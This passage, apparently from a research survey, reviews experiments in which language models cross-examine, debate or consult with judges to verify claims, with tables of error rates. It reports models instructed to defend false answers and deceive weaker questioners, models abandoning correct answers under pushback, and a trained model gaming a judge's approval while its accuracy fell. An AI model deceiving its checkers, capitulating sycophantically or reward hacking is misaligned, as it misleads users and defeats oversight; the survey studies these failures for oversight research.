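|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57–78% | 0.10–0.38 |
| One person and Claude | 57–72% | 0.23–0.46 |
| The majority of people and Claude | 68% | 0.42 |

On this measure, Claude agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. But agreement figures alone don't show that Claude accepted more of the counterexamples, 60% compared with 32% for the average person. Claude's verdict differed from a person's in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those Claude accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. As a judge, Claude would therefore accept too many objections and tend to reject sound definitions.

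Longer games did not clearly produce better definitions. In games of 50 rounds between models from three companies, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Claude's ratings of accuracy rose slightly over the first two rounds and then levelled off. The share of counterexamples it considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. When Claude Opus 4.5 played alone, 69% of its first counterexamples were valid, but only 17–30% were in rounds six to ten. Letting the models see the earlier rounds made little difference.

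Valid counterexamples might become rarer because fewer faults remain. The flat accuracy ratings are only weak evidence against this, since they come from the same model and no people rated the definitions for accuracy. The procedure may be part of the problem. The second model was instructed to revise the definition, so even a bad objection led to a change, and many later definitions read like lists of special cases. Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the same game, so it isn't clear whether people would have done better over 50 rounds.

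### Letting the respondent object

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a system that reverses the usual roles: a language model questions a human expert, who can reject bad objections. The system records what the expert accepts and denies about a topic. The model then looks for tensions, which are sets of these statements that it claims nobody can coherently hold together. The expert can retract a statement, refine it, or dispute the tension. Only tensions that the expert accepts enter the resulting knowledge base, so a spurious one wastes a turn of dialogue but does no further damage.

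This protection depends on the expert knowing more than the questioner. If the model defending the dose were the respondent, it could also use the right to contest to dismiss the parent's good questions. Someone else would then have to decide which dismissals were justified.

Allen tried the system on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from, with a respondent who had helped edit the standard's specifications. The model extracted ten commitments from the passage and raised seven challenges about points the passage left unclear, such as whether an activity can be instantaneous. Six of the seven matched design problems that Moreau and colleagues had reconstructed in 2015 from the working group's emails, issue tracker and teleconferences. The respondent also retracted one commitment made during the session, after they remembered another part of the standard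 in response to a challenge.

Allen calls this an illustration, not an evaluation. It was one session with one expert, who already knew the standard's history, so it can't show whether the model would raise problems that are new to an expert. The model's training data may also have included public discussion of the standard. Allen lists no challenge that the expert contested, so the session did not test the protection against spurious challenges.

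### Useful questions that miss the flaw

The example passage about capitalism comes with three questions that together earn full marks: what evidence shows that surpluses were insufficient, how to define and measure a sufficient surplus, and whether something else explains why money did not flow into industry. The first two concern the same premise, and the third assumes that money did not flow into industry. If it did, the speaker is wrong, and none of the questions directly challenges that mistake.

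The same can happen with the guideline. All six of Walton's questions about expert opinion would probably count as useful, because an answer to any of them could challenge the argument. But only the opinion question reveals that the guideline covers only adults. A model that picked three of the six at random would always score 100%, even though it would miss the opinion question half the time.

Usefulness scores also don't reward breadth. The test passages have about ten useful labelled questions each, so a system that asks three can raise at most about 30% of them, and fewer if its questions overlap. The data could be used to score coverage by listing the critical questions that apply to each scheme in a passage, removing duplicates, and counting how many the model asks. Calvo Figueras and Agerri measured how varied the wording was, but a model can vary its wording and still keep asking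 about one premise.

The PROV-O session comes closer to measuring coverage, because Moreau and colleagues' reconstruction lists 73 requirements. The model's challenges touch on 17 of them, and Allen judges that nearly all the others lie outside the passage. The expert can contest a false charge, but Allen acknowledges that the system has no remedy when the model fails to notice a tension.

A model that asks all the standard questions can still miss an uncommon flaw. A more direct test, which none of the studies above used, would start with sound arguments and plant one flaw in each, such as a false premise, a misquoted source or an unstated condition that does not hold. Researchers could then count how often a model's questions address the flaw and how often the answers reveal it. They would also need to have the model question the original arguments, to see how often it reports flaws that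 aren't there.

Such a test would measure the average detection rate only for flaws that the researchers thought to plant. A questioner that found 80% of them might still miss the errors models make on their own, so the result would not establish the limit on false passes that Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires.

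## Experiments in which one model questions another and the truth is known

Even with good questions, someone still has to put them to the respondent, weigh the answers and judge whether the claim is true. When researchers already know the truth, they can count how many false claims are accepted and how many true ones are rejected.

Most of the experiments below score the claim, not the argument for it. If a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning and the questioner rejects the answer because of that reasoning, the rejection counts as an error.

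### Looking for contradictions

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, based their method on courtroom questioning. One model makes a factual claim, for example that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. A second model, the examiner, writes questions about the claim, and the first model answers them. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before it judges whether the claim is correct. In the Hera example, the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the first model answered "Hymenaeus", and the examiner rejected the claim.

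Neither model can consult documents. The method assumes that a model with a false belief will contradict it in at least one answer about related facts.

Cohen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 questions from each of four collections, using models from 2022 and 2023. The examiner asked six or seven questions per examination on average. It gave no clear verdict in 9% to 15% of cases, which they counted as rejections. The table shows the results when ChatGPT played both roles and the verdict was the majority of three examinations.

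| Question set | Claims that were true | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Rejected claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 80.9% | 75.8% | about 97% | 86.6% |
| TriviaQA | 77.2% | 80.8% | 95.6% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 76.1% | 88.4% | 82.3% |
| PopQA | 45.6% | 84.0% | 85.0% | 87.0% |

The share of false claims rejected is called recall, and the last column is called precision. Precision alone can mislead: it is almost the same for LAMA and PopQA, but the examiner rejected about 3% of true claims in LAMA and 15% in PopQA. PopQA had many more false claims, so the wrong rejections made up a similar share of all rejections.

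Cohen and colleagues also tried just asking ChatGPT whether it was sure. It then retracted only 18% to 36% of its false claims, far fewer than were caught by asking specific questions.

The benefit of the follow-up questions is less clear. Cohen and colleagues report that when GPT-3 played both roles, the share of false claims it caught fell by about six or seven percentage points without them. But that figure appears to compare one examination without follow-ups to a majority of three with them. When single examinations are compared, GPT-3 caught slightly more false claims without follow-ups on three of the four sets, but its precision was 2 to 5 points lower on all four. The follow-up questions, which make this a cross-examination, seem to have protected true claims more than they exposed false ones.

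ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of the falsehoods it had made up on request, such as that a place called Fontenay is in Antarctica, compared with 76% to 84% of its own mistakes. A model that has invented a falsehood can often give the right answer when questioned, but it may repeat a mistake. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how well questioning catches real ones.

Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations to see what went wrong. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the respondent had answered at least one question incorrectly. They suggest that in such cases the model holds many false beliefs that agree with one another.

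In one example, ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Under questioning, it said that the shape has eight triangular faces, 12 edges and eight corners, with three edges meeting at each corner. These answers agree on the number of edges. Eight corners with three edges each would give 12, since each edge joins two corners, and eight triangles also give 12, since each edge belongs to two triangles. The examiner accepted the claim. However, in any solid with flat faces and no dents or holes, the number of corners plus the number of faces is two more than the number of edges, and in ChatGPT's answers it is four more. An examiner that applied this rule would have found the contradiction, so whether false answers look consistent depends partly on what the examiner knows.

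Some of the claims that the examiner rejected were counted as true but were only roughly true. For example, ChatGPT said that the Irish songwriter Ben Findon wrote "I'm in the Mood for Dancing", then told the examiner that Findon was British and had two co-writers. The rejection counted as an error because Findon was the expected answer, though a strict reader might agree with the examiner.

### Questions with a predicted answer

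A contradiction is easier to spot if the questioner knows beforehand which answer would be one. Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, built a system that works this out from the model's explanation:

1. It breaks the original question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
2. It looks for useful patterns, such as two statements about the same person.
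3. It turns a pattern into a yes-or-no question and records the answer that a consistent model would give.

For example, a model is asked which of two guests at a charity dinner is giving, the one donating items for an auction or the one handing out flyers. It chooses the guest with the flyers. The system then asks the model "Is donating items giving?" and expects the answer "no", because the model did not choose the guest who was donating. If the model answers "yes", the contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which of the two answers to give up.

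Villa and colleagues had people rate questions about 20 explanations. To get the top rating, a question had to be coherent, answerable with yes or no, and able to reveal a contradiction, and their system had to predict the right answer. They compared the best version of their system with the best version that left everything to a language model.

| | Cross-Examiner | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
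| Questions requested per explanation | 2 | 3 |
| Top-rated | 45.0% | 38.3% |
| Lower-rated | 25.0% | 55.0% |
| No usable output | 30.0% | 6.7% |

The samples had only 40 and 60 questions, so the difference in top ratings could easily be due to chance. The model alone produced more top-rated questions per explanation, 1.15 compared with 0.9. But it also produced more than three times as many poor ones, and a program can detect missing output more easily than a poor question. The ratings measure only the quality of the questions, so a system could score well without catching many false answers.

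### Defending answers to expert questions

*Trust but Verify* tests newer models on much harder material. The respondent answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that someone could check separately. A second model can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, and the exchange lasts up to 12 turns. An answer passes if the second model accepts it and the respondent never changed it.

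Zhang and colleagues reanalysed these runs by checking whether the respondent's first answer was correct. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers expert knowledge more broadly.

| Questions | Respondent and questioner | Accuracy if passed | Accuracy if not | False first answers that passed | True first answers that passed |
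|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

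The accuracy of the answers that passed means little unless it is compared with the model's accuracy before questioning. For the Gemini pair on GPQA, 97.3% of the answers that passed were correct, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was already right about 96% of the time. The examination improved accuracy by only about one percentage point and rejected 81 correct answers.

On HLE, the answers that passed Haiku's questioning were less accurate than the rest. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero, so it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that correct answers were more likely to pass. *Trust but Verify* suggests that the difference arose because Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess at all.

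A questioner can detect that one step doesn't follow from another with little knowledge of the subject, but it can usually detect a factual error only if it has the correct information. This may be why questioning worked better for some model pairs and subjects than for others, but the pairs differ in both models, so the comparison can't isolate the questioner's contribution.

Results can also vary a lot for the same pair. *Trust but Verify* gives a second set of figures for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA, where 77% of answers passed and 84.2% of those were right. The reported percentages imply that about half of the wrong final answers passed, compared with 15% of the wrong first answers in the run shown in the table.

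A simpler way to look for unreliable answers is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes, but questioning by another model caught some errors that repetition missed. Sonnet gave the same answer all eight times for 142 of the GPQA questions. That answer was right 96.3% of the time in the 107 cases where it also passed questioning by a version of Haiku told to challenge by default, and 77.1% of the time in the other 35 cases.

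None of these respondents was trying to deceive. In two further tests, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The increase could be due to chance.

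These results probably overstate how well Haiku resists deception. It also failed to pass a third of the true answers in the ordinary run, so some of its success may come from applying a strict standard to all answers. Haiku passed a larger share of Sonnet's genuine mistakes, 7 of 47, than of its deliberate ones. That matches what Cohen and colleagues found with invented falsehoods, although the number is small and genuine mistakes tend to come on harder questions. The tests cover only two sets of instructions, whereas Zhang and colleagues' theorems require a limit that holds for every strategy.

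### From error rates to odds

Someone who reads a verdict wants to know how likely the claim is to be true now that it has passed or failed. As in the conference schedule example, that depends on how many claims were false to begin with, as well as on the two error rates. Let f be the share of claims that are false, m the share of false claims that pass, and t the share of true claims that pass. The two error rates are m and 1 − t. Then:

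- The chance that a claim is true, given that it passed, is (1 − f)t / [(1 − f)t + fm].
- The chance that a claim is false, given that it failed, is f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + (1 − f)(1 − t)].

In the first GPQA run, 108 of Sonnet's first answers passed, and 101 of those (93.5%) were true. Only 40 of the 90 that failed were false, so an answer that failed was still more likely to be right than wrong. The next table keeps Haiku's error rates from that run and changes the share of false answers.

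| Answers that are false before questioning | Chance that a passed answer is true | Chance that a failed answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 22% |
| 24% (as in the GPQA run) | 94% | 44% |
| 50% | 82% | 72% |
| 90% | 33% | 96% |

When nine answers in ten are right, most failures are false alarms. When nine in ten are wrong, most passes are mistakes.

This calculation assumes that the questioner's error rates stay the same when the questions get harder, and they may not. On HLE, 81% of Sonnet's first answers were false. If Haiku's error rates had been the same as on GPQA, about 51% of the answers that passed would have been true, but only 15% were.

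Using odds separates the quality of an examination from the share of false claims. A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by t/m, and a failure multiplies the odds that it is false by (1 − m)/(1 − t). A multiplier of 1 means that the verdict provides no information.

| Examination | Pass multiplies the odds of "true" by | Failure multiplies the odds of "false" by |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT questioning itself, PopQA | 5.3 | 5.6 |
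| ChatGPT questioning itself, Natural Questions | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Haiku questioning Sonnet, GPQA | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini questioning GPT-5.4, GPQA | 12 | 2.1 |
| Haiku questioning Sonnet, HLE | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro questioning GPT-5.5, HLE | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The multiplier of 12 depends on just two false answers that passed. With one more, it would have been about 8, and with one fewer, about 24.

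Suppose a parent's model gives safe advice about doses nine times in ten, and an examination of that advice has the same error rates as Haiku's on GPQA. Advice that fails the examination still has a 78% chance of being safe.

### Giving up correct answers

Some of Sonnet's true answers may have failed because Sonnet abandoned them when Haiku challenged them, and the counts above don't separate these from the answers Haiku rejected. Other experiments measure capitulation directly by challenging a model after it answers correctly. Boshi Wang and colleagues ran such tests in 2023, as did Philippe Laban and colleagues in the "FlipFlop" experiment. Capitulation is a serious problem because, as *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out, a user who doubts a correct answer is poorly placed to notice that the retraction is wrong.

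Models change their answers more often when the challenge includes a false claim. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when told something false. Under pressure from false claims, 13% to 27.5% of initially correct judgments became incorrect. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up a correct answer in 18% of trials.

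Very small models do worse. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on trivia questions, using four scripted styles of pushback. The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases. The same challenges led them to correct only about 13% of their wrong answers.

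Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that pushback does more harm than good, which holds unless the model is usually wrong to begin with. If a model first answers a share p of questions correctly, a user who challenges every answer and accepts whatever the model says next loses correct answers on about 0.42p of the questions and gains them on 0.13(1 − p). The losses exceed the gains when p is above about 0.24.

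Aamir and Bin Adil found that a program that marks replies only by searching for the text of the correct answer understates capitulation by 18 to 24 percentage points. If the correct answer is "Volta" and a model writes "You're right, it wasn't Volta", the program finds the name and marks the reply as correct.

Researchers have also looked for the cause of capitulation inside the models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with it in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Removing the pattern lowered the rate at which the model changed its answers by 4.8 percentage points, or about 27%, so the pattern causes some of the model's capitulation but not most of it.

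*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compares 60 models and reports that newer ones hold their position under pressure more often than older ones. However, the study uses scripted scenes, and holding a position is only good if the position is right. A model that never changed its answers would keep its wrong ones under questioning as well as its right ones.

### Learning when to change an answer

A good respondent has to keep its correct answers and correct its wrong ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, train models to do both with what they call the Critic-Discernment Game:

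1. A model solves a maths problem.
2. If the solution is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without giving the right answer. If the solution is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake.
3. The model, which isn't told what kind of critic it faces, decides whether to change its answer.

All three roles start from the same model. After each round, Wang and colleagues train each role on the exchanges in which it succeeded. They keep a misleading criticism only if it fools the solver in more than three-quarters of repeated attempts, so the solver faces stronger attacks in the second round. They use several tests to check what Llama 3.1 8B has learned.

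| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solving school maths problems (GSM8K) | 85.3% | 86.8% |
| Solving harder problems (MATH500) | 49.4% | 51.7% |
| Judging whether a given step is correct, GSM8K | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Judging whether a given step is correct, MATH500 | 55.4% | 67.5% |
| Change in accuracy after rechecking its own answers, GSM8K | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |
| Change in accuracy after rechecking its own answers, MATH500 | +1.0 point | +1.4 points |

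The model became only slightly better at solving problems but considerably better at judging individual steps, where guessing would score 50%. When told to recheck its work, it changed less than half as many correct GSM8K answers to wrong ones as it had before, and it corrected about as many wrong answers. For this test, Wang and colleagues gave both versions of the model the same extra training in self-correction, so this training alone doesn't explain the difference.

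The model's success rate against the first-round misleading critic rose from 24.0% to 56.3%, so invented mistakes still misled it in more than four cases out of ten.

Both critics were necessary. Rechecking lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on GSM8K and 3.0 on MATH500 after training without the helpful critic, and by 1.2 and 0.5 points after training without the misleading one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained with only one kind of critic learns either to trust all criticism or to ignore it.

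In the game, wrong answers always get the helpful critic and right answers always get the misleading one, so the solver can win by judging its answer without assessing the criticism. The solver never faces a fair objection to a bad argument for a correct answer, such as a user pointing out that a guideline covers only adults when the dose is in fact safe.

### One model in both roles

*Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, a method from 2024, has a model check its own reasoning against critical questions before it answers.

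*Trust but Verify* tested self-questioning by having Sonnet write both sides of the exchange in a single reply. Sonnet always accepted its own answer unless the instructions required at least one challenge. With that requirement, 83.9% of the answers that passed were right, about the same as when Haiku was the questioner in the same set of results. But 70.3% of the answers that failed were also right, compared with 52.2% with Haiku. Failing was therefore much weaker evidence of a wrong answer when Sonnet questioned itself.

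Much of that weakness may come from having the model write both parts in one reply. *Trust but Verify* also reports a "self-play" run, in which the same model apparently played the two roles in separate conversations. There, 94.4% of the answers that passed were right, as were 56.2% of those that failed, which is close to the 93.5% and 51.1% for Sonnet and Haiku. A questioner that sees only the finished argument may be less likely to agree with it than one that has just written it.

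This doesn't show that sharing the same knowledge is harmless. Haiku is a smaller model from the same developer and may share many of Sonnet's false beliefs, so it is a poor stand-in for an independent questioner. A model that rereads its own argument can still notice a step that doesn't follow, but if it believes that an octahedron has eight corners, it won't object to the answer "eight".

Using a different model as the questioner does not always help. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT caught 76% to 84% of its own false claims and 74% to 77% of those made by LLaMA, a smaller model. The claims were different, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable. ChatGPT judged LLaMA's claims by LLaMA's answers, without a source to check them against.

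## Experiments with judges who question a model or watch it questioned

When ChatGPT examined LLaMA's claims, it both asked the questions and gave the verdict. Other researchers use a separate judge who doesn't know the answer, and measure whether questioning a model, or watching a second model argue against it, helps the judge decide better.

In the first set-up, called consultancy, one expert argues for an answer and a less informed judge questions the expert. Most researchers assign the expert the wrong answer half the time, so that a judge who always believes the expert will be right only half the time. In the second set-up, called debate, researchers usually assign one expert the right answer and the other the wrong one.

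The experts also have to know something the judge doesn't. Researchers can arrange this by hiding a text from the judge, or by choosing questions the experts know more about.

### A story the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. The judge saw a question about the story and two possible answers, but not the story. The experts had the story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions after each round, and gave a probability for each answer before choosing whether to continue.

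A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who answered 50–50 at the start and stopped would score −1. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them competitive debaters, played both experts and judges. In some sessions GPT-4 played the experts.

| Experts | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
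|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people debating | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 debating | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges of human debates were more accurate than judges who questioned a human consultant, and they needed fewer rounds. On average, those who questioned a consultant would have scored better by answering "50–50" without asking any questions. The difference in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.04), and remained so when the researchers allowed for differences between judges. They added consultancy months after they had started collecting debates.

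### What the judges failed to ask

Michael and colleagues reviewed the sessions where the judge chose wrongly. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, about 13 of 25, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than two human debaters combined, so they did not hide the evidence by saying little.

Michael and colleagues picked one transcript to illustrate how this can happen. The judge has to decide why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to two Cubans. Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, but the consultant argues that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, and quotes a remark of Pashkov's that seems to confirm it.

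The judge asks sensible questions, including what someone would use to argue for the other answer. The consultant replies that only the Cubans' arrest comes to mind, and that it would be hard to convince anyone with it. The judge asks for the first 500 characters of the story and then the last 500, but neither passage explains the sale. The consultant quotes a line in which Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table but omits the later line in which he leaves that invoice in a stolen car to incriminate them. After 11 turns from the consultant, the judge suspects that evidence is missing but gives the wrong answer a probability of 60%.

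In the human debate on the same question, the judge asked the debater defending the right answer how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The debater willingly answered by quoting the line about the stolen car. The judge then assigned the right answer a 99% probability.

The participants met to discuss what worked. Their advice to judges included asking a consultant to extend quotations, presenting the best case for the other answer and making the consultant disprove it, and requesting passages from parts of the story not yet covered. Dishonest consultants learned that they could appear cooperative and say there was no evidence for the other side. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the right evidence, but a random 500-character passage from a story of average length has only about a 2% chance of containing a particular line.

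### Do the judge's own questions help?

Two studies from 2024 used models in place of Michael and colleagues' human experts. Akbir Khan and colleagues kept the stories hidden from the judge, and found that debates between stronger models helped both weaker models and people to judge, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Zachary Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic problems in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Debate may therefore have worked with the stories largely because it brought out evidence the judge could not see.

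Neither comparison isolates the effect of the judge's questions, because a debate also adds a second expert. The direct test is to let the judge ask questions in some sessions and not in others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this in preliminary runs with a Qwen model, reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They found that the questions had no significant effect on accuracy and left them out of their main experiments. They note that Khan's team had also found no significant effect.

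That result concerns model judges. Michael and colleagues ran some pilot debates in which human judges could not ask questions, and thought these debates were more confusing. The experts kept returning to points they had already settled, while the judge's basic misunderstandings went uncorrected. But the researchers did not measure how much the questions improved accuracy.

### People who already have an opinion

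The judges of the hidden stories began with no opinion about the answer. But other judges may already have one, such as a parent who believes that a medicine is safe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment for such cases in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements.

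On the topic of supersonic aircraft, for example, a participant first says whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then choose between two statements about the 1970s, either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights or that it only supported research into them, and say how confident they are. After a three-round debate or consultancy, they choose again. Participants in the debate condition only read the debate, while those in the consultancy condition question the consultant themselves.

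The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and each participant judged one case. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 92 |
| Right beforehand | 41 (51.3%) | 38 (41.3%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Right afterwards | 39 (48.8%) | 53 (57.6%) |
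| Average confidence, out of 100 | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). Debate misled far fewer of the people who had started out right than consultancy did (4 of 38, compared with 18 of 41), but it did not correct a larger share of wrong answers.

After three rounds of questions, 44% of the people who had been right switched answers, as did 41% of those who had been wrong. If everyone had simply adopted the consultant's position, about half of each group would have switched. The questions seem to have done little to help people tell a consultant defending the truth from one defending a falsehood, yet they left people much more confident.

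The final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, are too close to establish a difference between groups of this size. The evidence for debate comes from the changes within each group, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Among people who began with the wrong view of the general topic, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after debate, so most still chose the false statement.

Beliefs about more familiar topics may be harder to change. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, compares 448 consultancies with 448 debates about COVID-19 claims. Judges were more accurate after debate whether they began with mainstream or sceptical views, but those with mainstream views benefited more. Sceptics changed their beliefs in similar ways under both formats.

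### Model judges with and without something to check

Carro and colleagues also had models judge the debates. The table shows how often some of these judges were right when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
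| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy.

Elasky and colleagues obtained more encouraging results with a different kind of debate. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for it. A critic then decides whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues alone. Elasky and colleagues call this open consultancy because the proposer isn't assigned an answer to defend.

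The judge is scored with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for correct solutions, does the same for incorrect ones, and averages the two results. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly. The transcripts were also reviewed to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself when its verdict was right.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding the critic | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
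|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are significant, though the one for the larger Qwen pair halves to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairs, the critic reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its rate of rejecting correct ones.

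Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge must check the objection instead of just repeating it. Both conditions held in the first three pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. Because they tested only five pairs, they present the rule as a hypothesis.

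### Do the two studies conflict?

Carro and colleagues conclude that weaker models don't reliably benefit from debate, while Elasky and colleagues found clear benefits in three pairs out of five. Much of the disagreement may come from what the judges had to decide. A model can check a critic's claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through that input, but a judge without sources can only compare a debater's claim that the United States banned supersonic flights with what it remembers. The model judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment usually remembered correctly, so a persuasive argument for the false statement could mislead them more than the opposing argument helped.

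Carro and colleagues' debaters had to oppose each other in every case, so an objection alone showed nothing about which side was right. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposer, so its disagreement was evidence against the solution, as long as the critic was good at spotting errors.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps when it gives judges information they lack. This fits both sets of results and would also explain why people gained more than most models. But people started at 41% and most of the models at about 85% or more, so the experiment doesn't show that people are better at judging debates. Carro and colleagues also did not vary the gap in knowledge directly.

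### Respondents who argue under orders

Researchers who order an expert to defend a falsehood know which answer is wrong, but the expert may be unusually bad at lying. In Michael and colleagues' sessions, judges identified the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 was defending the wrong one, and only 74% of the time when it was defending the right one. Judges learned to ask GPT-4 about the other answer, or for a summary of the whole story, because its replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. Human consultants were better at deceiving judges, and succeeded in 40% of the sessions in which they defended the wrong answer.

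Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 lied badly partly because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. If so, judges who catch it lying are detecting an effect of that training, which would not appear in genuine mistakes or in a model that had learned to deceive.

Newer models still need help to argue for a false position. Carro and colleagues feared that their debaters would drift towards the same truthful position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to the general belief behind its statement. In the supersonic example, the debater with the false statement had to argue that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft, against an opponent that could cite Concorde. A model that could pick its own false statement might pick one that is easier to defend.

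Assigning consultants to argue for false answers can also make consultancy look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Judges were right in about 60% of sessions with dishonest human consultants, which implies about 88% with honest ones if honest and dishonest sessions were equally common. If consultants were honest 90% of the time and judges behaved the same way, overall accuracy would be about 85%, close to the result for human debate. However, a judge who believed every consultant would be right 90% of the time, so questioning would matter mainly for the other 10%, and judges used to honest consultants might question them less carefully.

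Open consultancy does not force the consultant to lie, because the consultant argues for the answer it reached. Debate still beat open consultancy for three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairs, so forced lying does not explain all of debate's advantage.

A more natural test would be to question a model that has done something wrong without being told to. Evaluators could compare its answers with a record of its actions and count how often it admitted what it had done. Unlike experiments with assigned answers, this would show whether questioning can bring out something a model hides without being told to hide it.

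### When winning is the reward

Elasky and colleagues measured how well a judge labels answers, but developers would use such labels to train models. A model that earns a reward whenever a judge accepts its answer may learn to persuade the judge instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether adding a critic prevents reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the model argued alone as the solver, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%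 with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key.

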